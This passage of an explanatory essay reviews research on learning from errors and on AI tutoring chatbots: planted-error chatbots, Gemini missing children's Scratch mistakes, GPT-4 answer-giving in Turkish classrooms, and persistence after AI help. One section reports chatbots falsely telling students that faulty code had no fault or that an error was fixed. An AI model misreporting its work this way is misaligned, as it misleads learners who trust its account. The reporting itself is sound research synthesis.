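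*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Pupils who attempted problems before instruction did better than those who were taught first, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. When lessons followed the principles of productive failure closely, the advantage ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. Both groups normally get the instruction, so the estimate doesn't support leaving pupils to struggle alone. The struggle doesn't have to be as hard as possible either, since giving pupils extra support during the attempt made no significant difference in the experiments covered by another meta-analysis, *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021).

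Kapur also tested whether pupils learn as much from someone else's failure as from their own. Pupils who first examined another pupil's wrong solution learned more than pupils who started with instruction, but they gained less understanding of the concept than pupils who had made their own attempt. This suggests that learners gain less from an assistant's error than from their own. However, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021), in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, considered the evidence inconclusive on whether pupils have to generate the failed solutions themselves.

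### The case for correct examples

Many researchers think novices should mostly study worked examples, which are usually correct solutions with the steps written out. A novice who searches for a solution has to keep a lot in mind at once, which leaves little capacity for learning the method. A correct example removes the search. An erroneous example adds to the burden because the learner has to remember the correct steps, find the wrong one, explain why it is wrong and replace it. Some teachers also worry that pupils will simply remember the mistake.

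Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies and found that worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations on average. The gains were larger in studies that used only correct examples than in those that used incorrect ones, alone or alongside correct ones. This comparison is weak evidence because the studies also differed in their pupils and topics, but it gives little support for replacing correct examples with incorrect ones.

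*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) gives a more direct estimate. It combined 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem-solving, and found that erroneous examples had an advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. This advantage is much smaller than the delayed benefit in the first decimal experiment. Some of it also comes from comparisons with problem-solving, which may be easier to outperform than a good correct example when the learners are novices.

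The two meta-analyses also found different effects of explanation. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples worked better when learners had to explain the error or received an explanation of it. Barbieri and colleagues found that asking learners to explain worked examples reduced the benefit. Both could be right if explaining a correct step often adds work but little understanding, while learners who don't explain a wrong step may not see what is wrong with it. Neither result tests this idea directly.

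Barbieri and Silla report an experiment with 206 algebra pupils that compared three kinds of example. Some pupils explained correct solutions, some explained wrong ones, and some saw correct solutions but answered questions about a mistake that someone could make. A control group only solved problems. All three kinds of example improved pupils' grasp of algebraic concepts by about the same amount. Only the pupils who explained wrong solutions became significantly better than the control group at solving equations, but they were not significantly better than those who explained correct solutions. According to Barbieri and Silla's analysis, the mistakes helped because they led pupils to write about the principles behind each step.

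This is a reasonable reply to the claim that showing novices mistakes harms them, but it does not show that mistakes are necessary. Well-designed lessons with mistakes seem to be slightly better than the alternatives on average, and sometimes no better. The algebra pupils who considered a possible mistake while looking at a correct solution are particularly relevant to AI, because an assistant could ask its users to do the same without giving them a wrong answer.

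### How an assistant's ordinary errors differ

The pupils in the decimal lessons knew there was an error and could not continue until they had dealt with it. The program also showed them when they were wrong. But nothing warns the nurse who copies 2.25 millilitres onto a child's chart that the figure is wrong, and the nurse can finish the job without thinking about it. If the child then recovers more slowly than expected, perhaps nobody will connect that with the dose, and the error will go uncorrected. A learner is in much the same position when a chatbot's mistakes are hidden among good explanations.

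The researchers also chose mistakes that reflect common misconceptions. Many pupils believe that longer decimals are larger, so correcting the fictional pupil may also correct their own understanding. An assistant's error may have nothing to do with what its user believes. If it misreads a number on a label, a user who notices avoids a wrong answer but may have no misconception to correct.

Pupils practised explaining and correcting errors, which should help them recognise similar ones later. But the program announced every mistake, so they never had to suspect an error or decide whether to check an answer. The simulator operators, by contrast, already knew how to diagnose a fault and had to learn when to look for one. The lessons are therefore much stronger evidence that errors can help people acquire a skill than that errors keep them alert.

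A reliable assistant could also support these lessons by writing a wrong solution on request, telling the learner that it contains a mistake, and checking the correction. It would probably do this better than an assistant that makes mistakes by accident, because one that gets a problem wrong cannot be relied on to correct the learner.

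## Tutoring chatbots with hidden errors

Learners get no warning when a chatbot makes a mistake. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well people cope with such mistakes while learning introductory statistics. They built a chatbot tutor into a website resembling an online course and programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying.

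The 177 participants were college students and other adults, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the institute where the lead researcher, Tiffany Li, works. They worked through practice problems, consulting the chatbot when they chose, and could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports, so participants had more reason to check the answers than most people who study with a chatbot at home.

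On average, participants still had only about a 15 per cent chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent on the same problems in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that assignment to groups was not fully random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people in them. The researchers used statistical methods to estimate how much the errors caused, and 30 points is a large gap for such differences alone to explain. It is less clear how much the errors affected what people retained. Participants had the chatbot while they did the practice problems, so these scores measure assisted performance, and someone who has just been given a wrong formula will naturally get the next problem wrong. However, Li and colleagues also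 found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task.

Some participants may have noticed an error and not reported it. But if many had quietly ignored the wrong answers, the practice scores would not have been so low.

### Why the learners missed the errors

Suppose a learner asks a chatbot for the standard error of an average, which indicates how far a sample's average is likely to be from the population's average. The sample has 25 people and a standard deviation of 10. The correct method is to divide 10 by the square root of 25, which gives 2, but the chatbot divides 10 by 25 and gives 0.4. The arithmetic is right, and 0.4 looks as plausible as 2 to a beginner. The learner could find the correct method in a textbook within a minute, but needs a reason to check.

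Many participants felt no need to check the chatbot's answer if they saw no conflict with what they already knew, as Tiffany Li explains in the Stevens News article. An experienced statistician could reasonably work this way. But a beginner who has never seen the formula will find no conflict, and one who remembers it wrongly may find a conflict only when the chatbot is right. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better because the subject was new to them and its answers were fluent and confident.

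Prior knowledge therefore affects whether people check an answer and whether they recognise what is wrong with it. The simulator operators had that knowledge, but many of the statistics learners would have had to get it from the textbook, which they had little reason to open unless they suspected a mistake.

People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell most among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, and among women. The effect of prior knowledge fits the participants' accounts, since someone who already knows the formula can ignore a wrong one without reporting it. The larger drop among women is harder to explain.

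Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to look for information, similarly found that when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it less and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to end up with the right one. When the chatbot was right, people who trusted it more were more likely to end up with the right answer. Distrust seems to protect people from wrong answers partly by making them reject answers in general.

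### When a tutor misses the learner's mistake

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites 2023 research which found that feedback is particularly harmful when it calls a wrong answer correct, because students have more trouble detecting that kind of error. Students have no reason to return to a problem once the tutor has accepted their answer, whereas if it wrongly rejects a good answer, they have to return to the problem and may discover the tutor's mistake. The simulator operators faced the same difficulty when their aid raised no alarm.

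Tutors in actual use often make this kind of error. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Google's assistant Gemini and talked to it while they wrote programs in Scratch, a language of coloured blocks that snap together. The researchers coded 1,170 cases from classrooms. There was a mistake in 555 of them, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two thirds. In one case, it replied that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. It diagnosed a nonexistent mistake in only 48 cases.

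Older students run into the same problem. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who was asked to repair some faulty code. The chatbot failed several times to produce a solution and eventually replied that the code had no fault. The student then had to decide whether the exercise or the chatbot was wrong, and the direct way to decide was to find the fault, as the exercise already required. In another exchange, the chatbot said it had fixed an error, but the computer still displayed an error message. That student could not understand the message but at least had evidence from outside the chatbot that something was wrong.

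Some other tutoring chatbots rarely state anything false. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, and flagged factual errors in its drafts. They found five in 3,617 messages, or about one in 700. In one, the model gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. This rate is not directly comparable with the Scratch researchers' rate, because they counted failures to spot a child's mistake rather than false statements. With false statements this rare, any benefit from them would have to come from a less accurate tutor or from planted errors.

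### A trial in which wrong feedback seemed to help

One randomized trial found that learners improved even when all of their tutor's feedback contained errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. A language model had written the feedback. Errors appeared in none of it for one group, half of it for a second, and all of it for a third. A fourth group received no feedback. The researchers compared learners' scores on the same questions before and after the lessons.

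Learners improved significantly when all the feedback was right and when all of it was wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than learners who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that learners who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. This group did spend more time on the problems, and was more confused, than the group without feedback.

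That explanation is plausible, but the extra time could have helped them even if the errors taught them nothing. The groups averaged only about 63 people, and a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the two groups differed. The questions were the same before and after, so learners may have improved on them without being able to solve new ones. Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research.

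Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. The published summary is inconsistent about how useful they found it. According to its conclusion, learners found the feedback less useful as errors increased, but according to an earlier sentence, the group whose feedback was always wrong found it most useful. If the conclusion is right, learners benefited from feedback they thought little of, much as the pupils in the first decimal experiment learned more from the lesson they liked less.

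The mathematics trial conflicts with the statistics study less than it seems to. In the statistics study, Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that made none, whereas the mathematics trial found that wrong feedback was better than no feedback. Both findings could hold for the same tutor. The measures also differed, since the large gap in statistics was in practice scores and the mathematics result was a gain between two tests.

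The errors were probably also easier to notice in the mathematics trial. After several bad explanations in a row, a learner can conclude that the tutor is unreliable and solve the problem alone. When feedback is right half the time, the learner has to tell the good explanations from the bad, which takes more knowledge. Ordinary chatbots' feedback is much more like this mixture than like feedback that is always wrong, and the mixture produced no clear benefit.

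Another difference is that feedback normally comes after an attempt, so the mathematics learners presumably had their own answer to compare it with. The statistics learners could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) found that trying a problem first matters even when explanations are good. People practised school mathematics and then answered new questions without help. Explanations from a language model improved their later scores more than correct answers alone did, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems before reading the explanations.

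In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned more than those who saw only the correct answers, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

The kind of error may explain why these explanations did so little damage. Suppose a chatbot says to divide 10 by the square root of 25 but gives the answer as 2.5. The learner has still seen the right method and can use it next time. The chatbot that divides by 25 has taught the wrong method, so a learner who follows it carefully will get the next problem wrong too. In the statistics study, the planted errors were in the facts that people were there to learn. An error rate that counts both kinds of mistake equally does little to predict how much harm a tutor will do.

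### Producing doubt without errors

If errors help by making people doubtful, a designer might be able to produce the doubt without the errors. The statistics researchers tried this in a second quasi-experimental study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). They tested two modified versions of a chatbot that still made mistakes, one that gave shorter answers and one that always expressed uncertainty.

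People detected more of the errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot's answers were shorter. A reader can sometimes spot a flawed argument without knowing much about the subject, and this is presumably easier when the argument is short. But a wrong formula is just as convincing in a short answer as in a long one. To find that error, the learner has to check another source, and people did not do so more often when answers were shorter.

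The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that such warnings need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need something to keep them engaged. A learner who rejects the chatbot's formula but doesn't look up the right one avoids an error without learning anything.

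Constant expressions of uncertainty also don't show learners which answers to check. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and adds a warning to every one, the learner knows only that some are wrong. If it instead adds warnings to eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones, a learner who checks just those 17 will look at eight of the ten errors. A random 17 would include fewer than two errors on average. Selective warnings, of the kind that Wickens and colleagues recommended for automation, are therefore far more useful than constant ones if wrong answers are much more likely to get them.

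Many products carry a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with a computer tutor, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. In each of seven classes, the researchers randomly chose twelve pupils to see a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The message appeared three times, once before each new method of solving the equations. The other pupils saw a message asking them to read Maddox's messages carefully.

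The researchers had written all the hints in advance, and none contained an error, so any difference between the groups came from the warning. Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time spent on each step.

Oddly, pupils asked for more help from a tutor they had just been told might be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted more hints to clarify ones they doubted, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Asking for another hint to clarify a doubtful one would be a weak check, because both hints come from the same tutor. Lower confidence might make pupils rely on the tutor more. Counting hint requests is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the researchers acknowledge that pupils can also abuse help by asking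 for hints instead of thinking.

The experiment does not show whether the warning helped pupils catch errors, because there were none. It also does not show whether the pupils learned more. The researchers had planned a test after the lessons, but many pupils could not take it because classes were unexpectedly cancelled, and the researchers did not report the results.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a classroom experiment with 199 students on a database course at a Canadian university. The students first answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4. In half the experimental conditions, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The tutor turned out to be unhelpful and sometimes misleading on this question, although the researchers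 had not planted any errors.

Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting the chatbot, while their confidence in their answers rose by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who did not. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the evidence that the reminders helped is suggestive at best. Bo and colleagues did not test what students could do later without the chatbot.

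The tutor misled many of these students, even though they had rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at about 3 out of 7 before the experiment and had worked out their own answers before seeing the tutor's. Attempting a problem first gives a learner something to compare with the tutor's answer, but when the two differ, the learner still has to decide which is right. Some students did not want to make that decision and asked for citations or guarantees of accuracy. One wanted an assurance that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

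### The knowledge needed to notice an error

To detect an error, learners need some of the knowledge they are trying to gain. A learner has to know about the square root to see that the standard error should be 2, and a learner who knows this has less need of the explanation. Beginners are therefore often least likely to find the errors that might teach them most. In the mathematics trial, too, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

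People who have studied a subject can be much better at spotting these errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments, but they also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76, so some of their success came from general suspicion.

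The engineering students' knowledge cannot fully explain the contrast with the 15 per cent in statistics, because the researchers asked them directly whether each solution was correct. The statistics learners had practice problems to finish and had to decide for themselves when to stop and check. Engineering students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. Frequent use may have made them less critical, but students who find engineering difficult may also use AI more.

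Learners can sometimes catch a tutor's error without already knowing the material, because checking an answer can take much less knowledge than finding it. Suppose a tutor says that the solution to *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 is *x* = 7 and *y* = 3. A pupil who has no idea how to solve the equations can still substitute the numbers and see that they fit the first equation but not the second, since 7 − 3 is 4. The pupil now has a reason to try again and a way to tell when the answer is right (*x* = 6 and *y* = 4). Programmers can often check code by running it. There is no such easy test for the standard error or for an explanation of what a statistical result means.

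A teacher could show pupils how to make these checks before they start using a tutor. That would help more than a general warning because pupils would know what to do when they doubt an answer. Where no simple check exists, Tiffany Li suggests in the Stevens News article that students should perhaps wait to use a chatbot until they know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. But students who have just met a concept are often the ones who most want it explained.

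## Practising mathematics with an answer-giving assistant

Pupils who are stuck on an exercise often want the answer more than an explanation, and most chatbots will give it to them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested how this affects learning at a high school in Turkey. The chatbot in the study was wrong about half the time, so the experiment also gives some idea of whether frequent errors stop pupils from depending on an assistant.

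Nearly a thousand pupils in the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades took part in four 90-minute sessions during the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

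The researchers randomly assigned each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for every problem, and the researchers instructed GPT Tutor to give hints without revealing the full answer.

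In one practice problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A pupil who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a complete solution. GPT Tutor would ask what the pupil had tried, and might then ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table shows the average scores out of 100, calculated from estimates in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

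| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had used textbooks without a chatbot, which is a fairly pure case of dependence. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group, so the hints avoided the loss, but the much higher practice scores did not lead to better exam results.

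Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment did not measure how much either group remembered a week later.

### Problems the chatbot got wrong

Bastani and colleagues measured GPT Base's error rate by sending it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. The chatbot gave the right answer 51 per cent of the time. In 42 per cent of cases it made what the researchers call a logical error, meaning that at least some of its steps were wrong, and in 8 per cent the steps were right but it miscalculated. The error rate varied widely between problems. These figures describe a 2023 chatbot, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. They also come from the researchers'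 own queries, and pupils who asked follow-up questions may have received different answers.

An arithmetic error can be easier to catch than a conceptual one. The right answer to the problem about the parallel line is 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. A chatbot that used the correct method but added 4 and 9 to get 12 would give 2*x* − 3*y* + 12 = 0. A pupil could catch this by substituting −2 for *x* and 3 for *y*, which makes the left side −1 instead of 0. But if the chatbot took the slope of the original line to be 2, a mistake on the teachers' list, it would give *y* = 2*x* + 7. That line also passes through (−2, 3), so substitution would not reveal the mistake. To catch it, the pupil would have to know how to find a slope from an equation, which is part of what the problem was meant to teach.

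Pupils seem to have caught few errors of either kind. The researchers' estimates imply that, compared with pupils using textbooks, GPT Base users scored about 36 points higher in practice on problems the chatbot always got right and about 9 points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. Many users were presumably making commission errors on the problems with logical errors.

The assistant's miscalculations lowered practice scores by about as much as its logical errors did. Bastani and colleagues regard this as a sign that pupils copied its answers, since high-school pupils who read the solutions would be able to notice some of the arithmetic mistakes. But miscalculations were uncommon, so the estimate of their effect is rough. The chat records are stronger evidence of copying. Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor sent more messages and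 increasingly used them to ask for help or try out their own answers.

The researchers found no significant evidence that pupils did especially badly on exam problems matching those where the chatbot had made logical errors, as they should have if the errors had taught them wrong methods. This makes sense if pupils were copying solutions without reading them, since they would then have learned neither right methods nor wrong ones. The chatbot with planted errors in the statistics study may have done more harm partly because people were relying on it for explanations.

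The exam evidence is less certain than the practice evidence. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base users would have lost about 3.5 points even on exam problems matching practice problems the chatbot always got right. This is roughly two thirds of the average loss, but the margin of error includes both no loss and the full average loss. The researchers also did not choose which problems the chatbot got wrong. Pupils with GPT Tutor, which rarely made mistakes, also did somewhat worse on exam problems matching those where GPT Base made logical errors, so something about those problems may have affected the estimates.

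Pupils kept copying from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. This prepared them badly for the exam, but it was a sensible way to earn practice marks. Pupils with only a textbook scored 28 out of 100 in practice, so most pupils could expect the chatbot's answer to be better than their own. In Wickens and Dixon's analysis, aids stopped being useful below about 70 per cent reliability. GPT Base was well below that but still raised practice scores, because these pupils found the problems so hard.

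Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were either unable to detect the chatbot's failures or unwilling to make the effort. It would be useful to know which, because the two problems need different remedies.

### An assistant that had the right answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant on one of the harder problems, (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), could type "answer?" and get 49/120. After the twelfth problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone.

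People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20 per cent against 11 per cent. Pay did not depend on how many problems people solved, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the assistant's help. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group, but only six of the 191 in the group with the assistant. The people left in the comparison group were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with.

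The researchers corrected this in a second experiment, with 667 people, by testing everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions that group had already seen, and removed it when they removed the assistant. This time people who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the comparison group. The gap was much smaller than in the first experiment but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

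The third experiment tested reading comprehension instead of fractions and had 201 participants. After the assistant was removed, participants who had used it got 76 per cent of the questions right, compared with 89 per cent in the comparison group, and they skipped more questions.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment. The participants may have lost patience more than skill. Adults who can work with fractions are unlikely to forget how in 15 minutes, but they may find it tedious to do the work themselves again. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take. If so, the effect might be weaker when people have a stake in the result, as the Turkish pupils did.

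The comparison group, which worked without the assistant, also got more practice. In the fraction experiments, the program showed the correct solution after each wrong answer, and this group submitted more wrong answers, so they had more chances to learn from their mistakes. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so it is unclear whether the differences would have lasted until the next day.

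### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61 per cent) said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they had not used it. On the last three problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent and skipped 13 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent.

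The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers were worse at fractions. But the researchers did not assign anyone to ask for hints, and people who choose hints may care more about doing the problems themselves. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the comparison group. Neither group had any help from the AI, so that gap must come from differences between the people in each group or from chance, given how few people went without the assistant. The same explanations could account for the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, which is about the same size.

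People who had asked for hints did no better than those who had worked alone. The Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor also did no better on their exam than pupils who had worked alone, and in that study the researchers decided who got hints. In both studies, people who got hints did better than those who got answers, but there is no sign that they learned more than they would have from ordinary practice.

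Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them. The Turkish experiment alone cannot show which of these differences protected the pupils. Liu and colleagues' assistant also had the correct solutions but gave them out freely, and its users did worse afterwards. Withholding the solutions was therefore probably the more important part of GPT Tutor's design.

Research on worked examples found that people can learn a good deal from correct solutions. Someone with the assistant could have used its answers to the first twelve problems as worked examples. But people have to study an example to learn from it, and someone who only wants to enter an answer such as 49/120 doesn't need to know how to work it out.

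The two studies give some support to both sides of the argument about fallible assistants. People can do worse once an assistant is taken away even if its answers were right, which counts against the view that accuracy is enough. But the Turkish pupils' chatbot was wrong half the time and most of them kept asking it for answers, so there is also little support for the hope that errors will make people think for themselves.

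These experiments do not show whether errors make the loss larger or smaller. The Turkish pupils' loss of about 5 points is close to the 6 points in the second fraction experiment, but the experiments differed in other ways, so the similarity does not show that reliability makes no difference. The Turkish pupils were teenagers reviewing new and difficult material for a grade, while the others were adults paid a fixed amount to do arithmetic they had learned years before. One comparison group had textbooks and the other had three solved problems. Pupils might have copied even more from a more accurate GPT Base, or the few who read its solutions might have learned something.

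To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to versions of the same assistant with different error rates, then test them without it some days later. Asking them to find mistakes in an AI's work would also help. Neither study did this, so their evidence about people's ability to oversee AI is indirect.

### Studies that found less harm or some benefit

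Most research on AI in education cannot establish cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that a repository at Stanford University contained 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. In November, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review based on that repository, counted only 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. Five of the new studies of AI tools for students took place in American schools, where the March edition had found none.

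Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that the review of 52 studies found some uses of AI more promising than others, with caveats about almost all of them. The Turkish experiment fits this pattern, because GPT Tutor's hints were better for pupils than GPT Base's answers but only prevented harm.

Combining many studies does not necessarily make the evidence more reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in research summaries that had all reached favourable conclusions about AI in education. Some individual experiments are more informative. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) explains that in January 2026 David Deming could find only a few good studies, which clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, after reading more than 75, most of them randomised trials,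 Deming had found some cause for optimism.

One experiment found that unrestricted help was better than restricted help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study several pages of an economics textbook. Some students had only the text. Others could also question a tutor based on GPT-4, either from the beginning or after ten minutes of reading on their own. Everyone then took a test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

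Students who had the tutor from the beginning scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read first did not do significantly better than the text-only group, although the researchers had expected them to do best. The difference between the two tutor groups fell just short of statistical significance. Students who had to read first asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, which the researchers think interrupted their studying. Those who had it all along used it gradually more as they read.

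The tasks gave students very different reasons to use the AI, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. The Berlin students had no exercises to complete while studying, so they had nothing to copy. They could earn money only by remembering and understanding the material on a test they would take alone, so the tutor was useful to them only if it helped them do that. Unrestricted access to an AI may therefore do little harm when students cannot get credit for its answers. The Berlin test came immediately after studying, so the gain might not last.

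Another way to discourage copying is to charge for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people in three groups solved logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the groups could ask an assistant to reveal the position of one object at a time, and its answers were always right. Then everyone worked alone again.

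A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Getting a whole solution took at least five requests, which would deduct 0.5 points in the first group and 0.9 in the second. People made 6.7 requests on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger one, although this difference is statistically weak.

After the assistant was removed, all three groups were about equally accurate, including the group that had never had it. But the group charged the low price for help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group charged the high price and 92 for the group that had never had the assistant. Low-priced help may therefore have slowed people's later work without making it less accurate. However, the study could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy, because about 40 per cent of the people who could ask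 for help never did.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. The researchers estimated that one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers later. The associations were small and only just reached the researchers' threshold, and people chose how long to work alone. Still, they suggest that a person can ask for help often and learn from the task, provided they think about it first.

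### Requiring pupils to solve the next problem

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule meant to make thinking unavoidable. More than 6,000 pupils in grades six to eight in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, practised mathematics for one lesson using a computer program with videos and exercises. Half of them, chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The others could move on much sooner.

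The researchers also gave a random half of the pupils an AI tutor, so some pupils had both the rule and the tutor, some had only one, and some had neither. The tutor avoided giving direct answers. When a pupil made a mistake, it could take them through the problem step by step, whereas pupils without the tutor saw only a worked solution. Under the rule, copying a solution would not help a pupil much, because the next question was different. The researchers hoped this would give pupils a reason to pay attention to the tutor's help.

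Among pupils without the tutor, requiring three correct answers in a row before moving on raised the share who achieved this on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. These pupils also completed nearly five more questions, but a week later they did no better on a test than pupils who had been free to move on. Some may have understood the material and then forgotten it, and others may have kept trying until they got three right by luck.

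Pupils who had both the tutor and the rule worked more slowly than those with only the rule, but recovered better from mistakes. After a wrong answer, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They also needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, although that recovery took nearly three minutes longer. This comparison is imperfect because the tutor also affected who made mistakes.

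A week later, 40.2 per cent of pupils who had both the tutor and the rule correctly answered a new test question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0 per cent of pupils who had only the rule. The difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the corresponding question from a topic they had not practised, which makes it less likely that the tutor group just had better pupils. The gain is small, but practice without the tutor or the rule seems to have added only about 4 percentage points on this kind of question.

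This is one of the few results here from a delayed test, and it favours AI help. But one lesson and a four-question test cannot show what regular use would do. Using the tutor also took time, which left pupils less of the lesson for the second, harder exercise. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that future tutors could save time by stepping in only when pupils are likely to be stuck.

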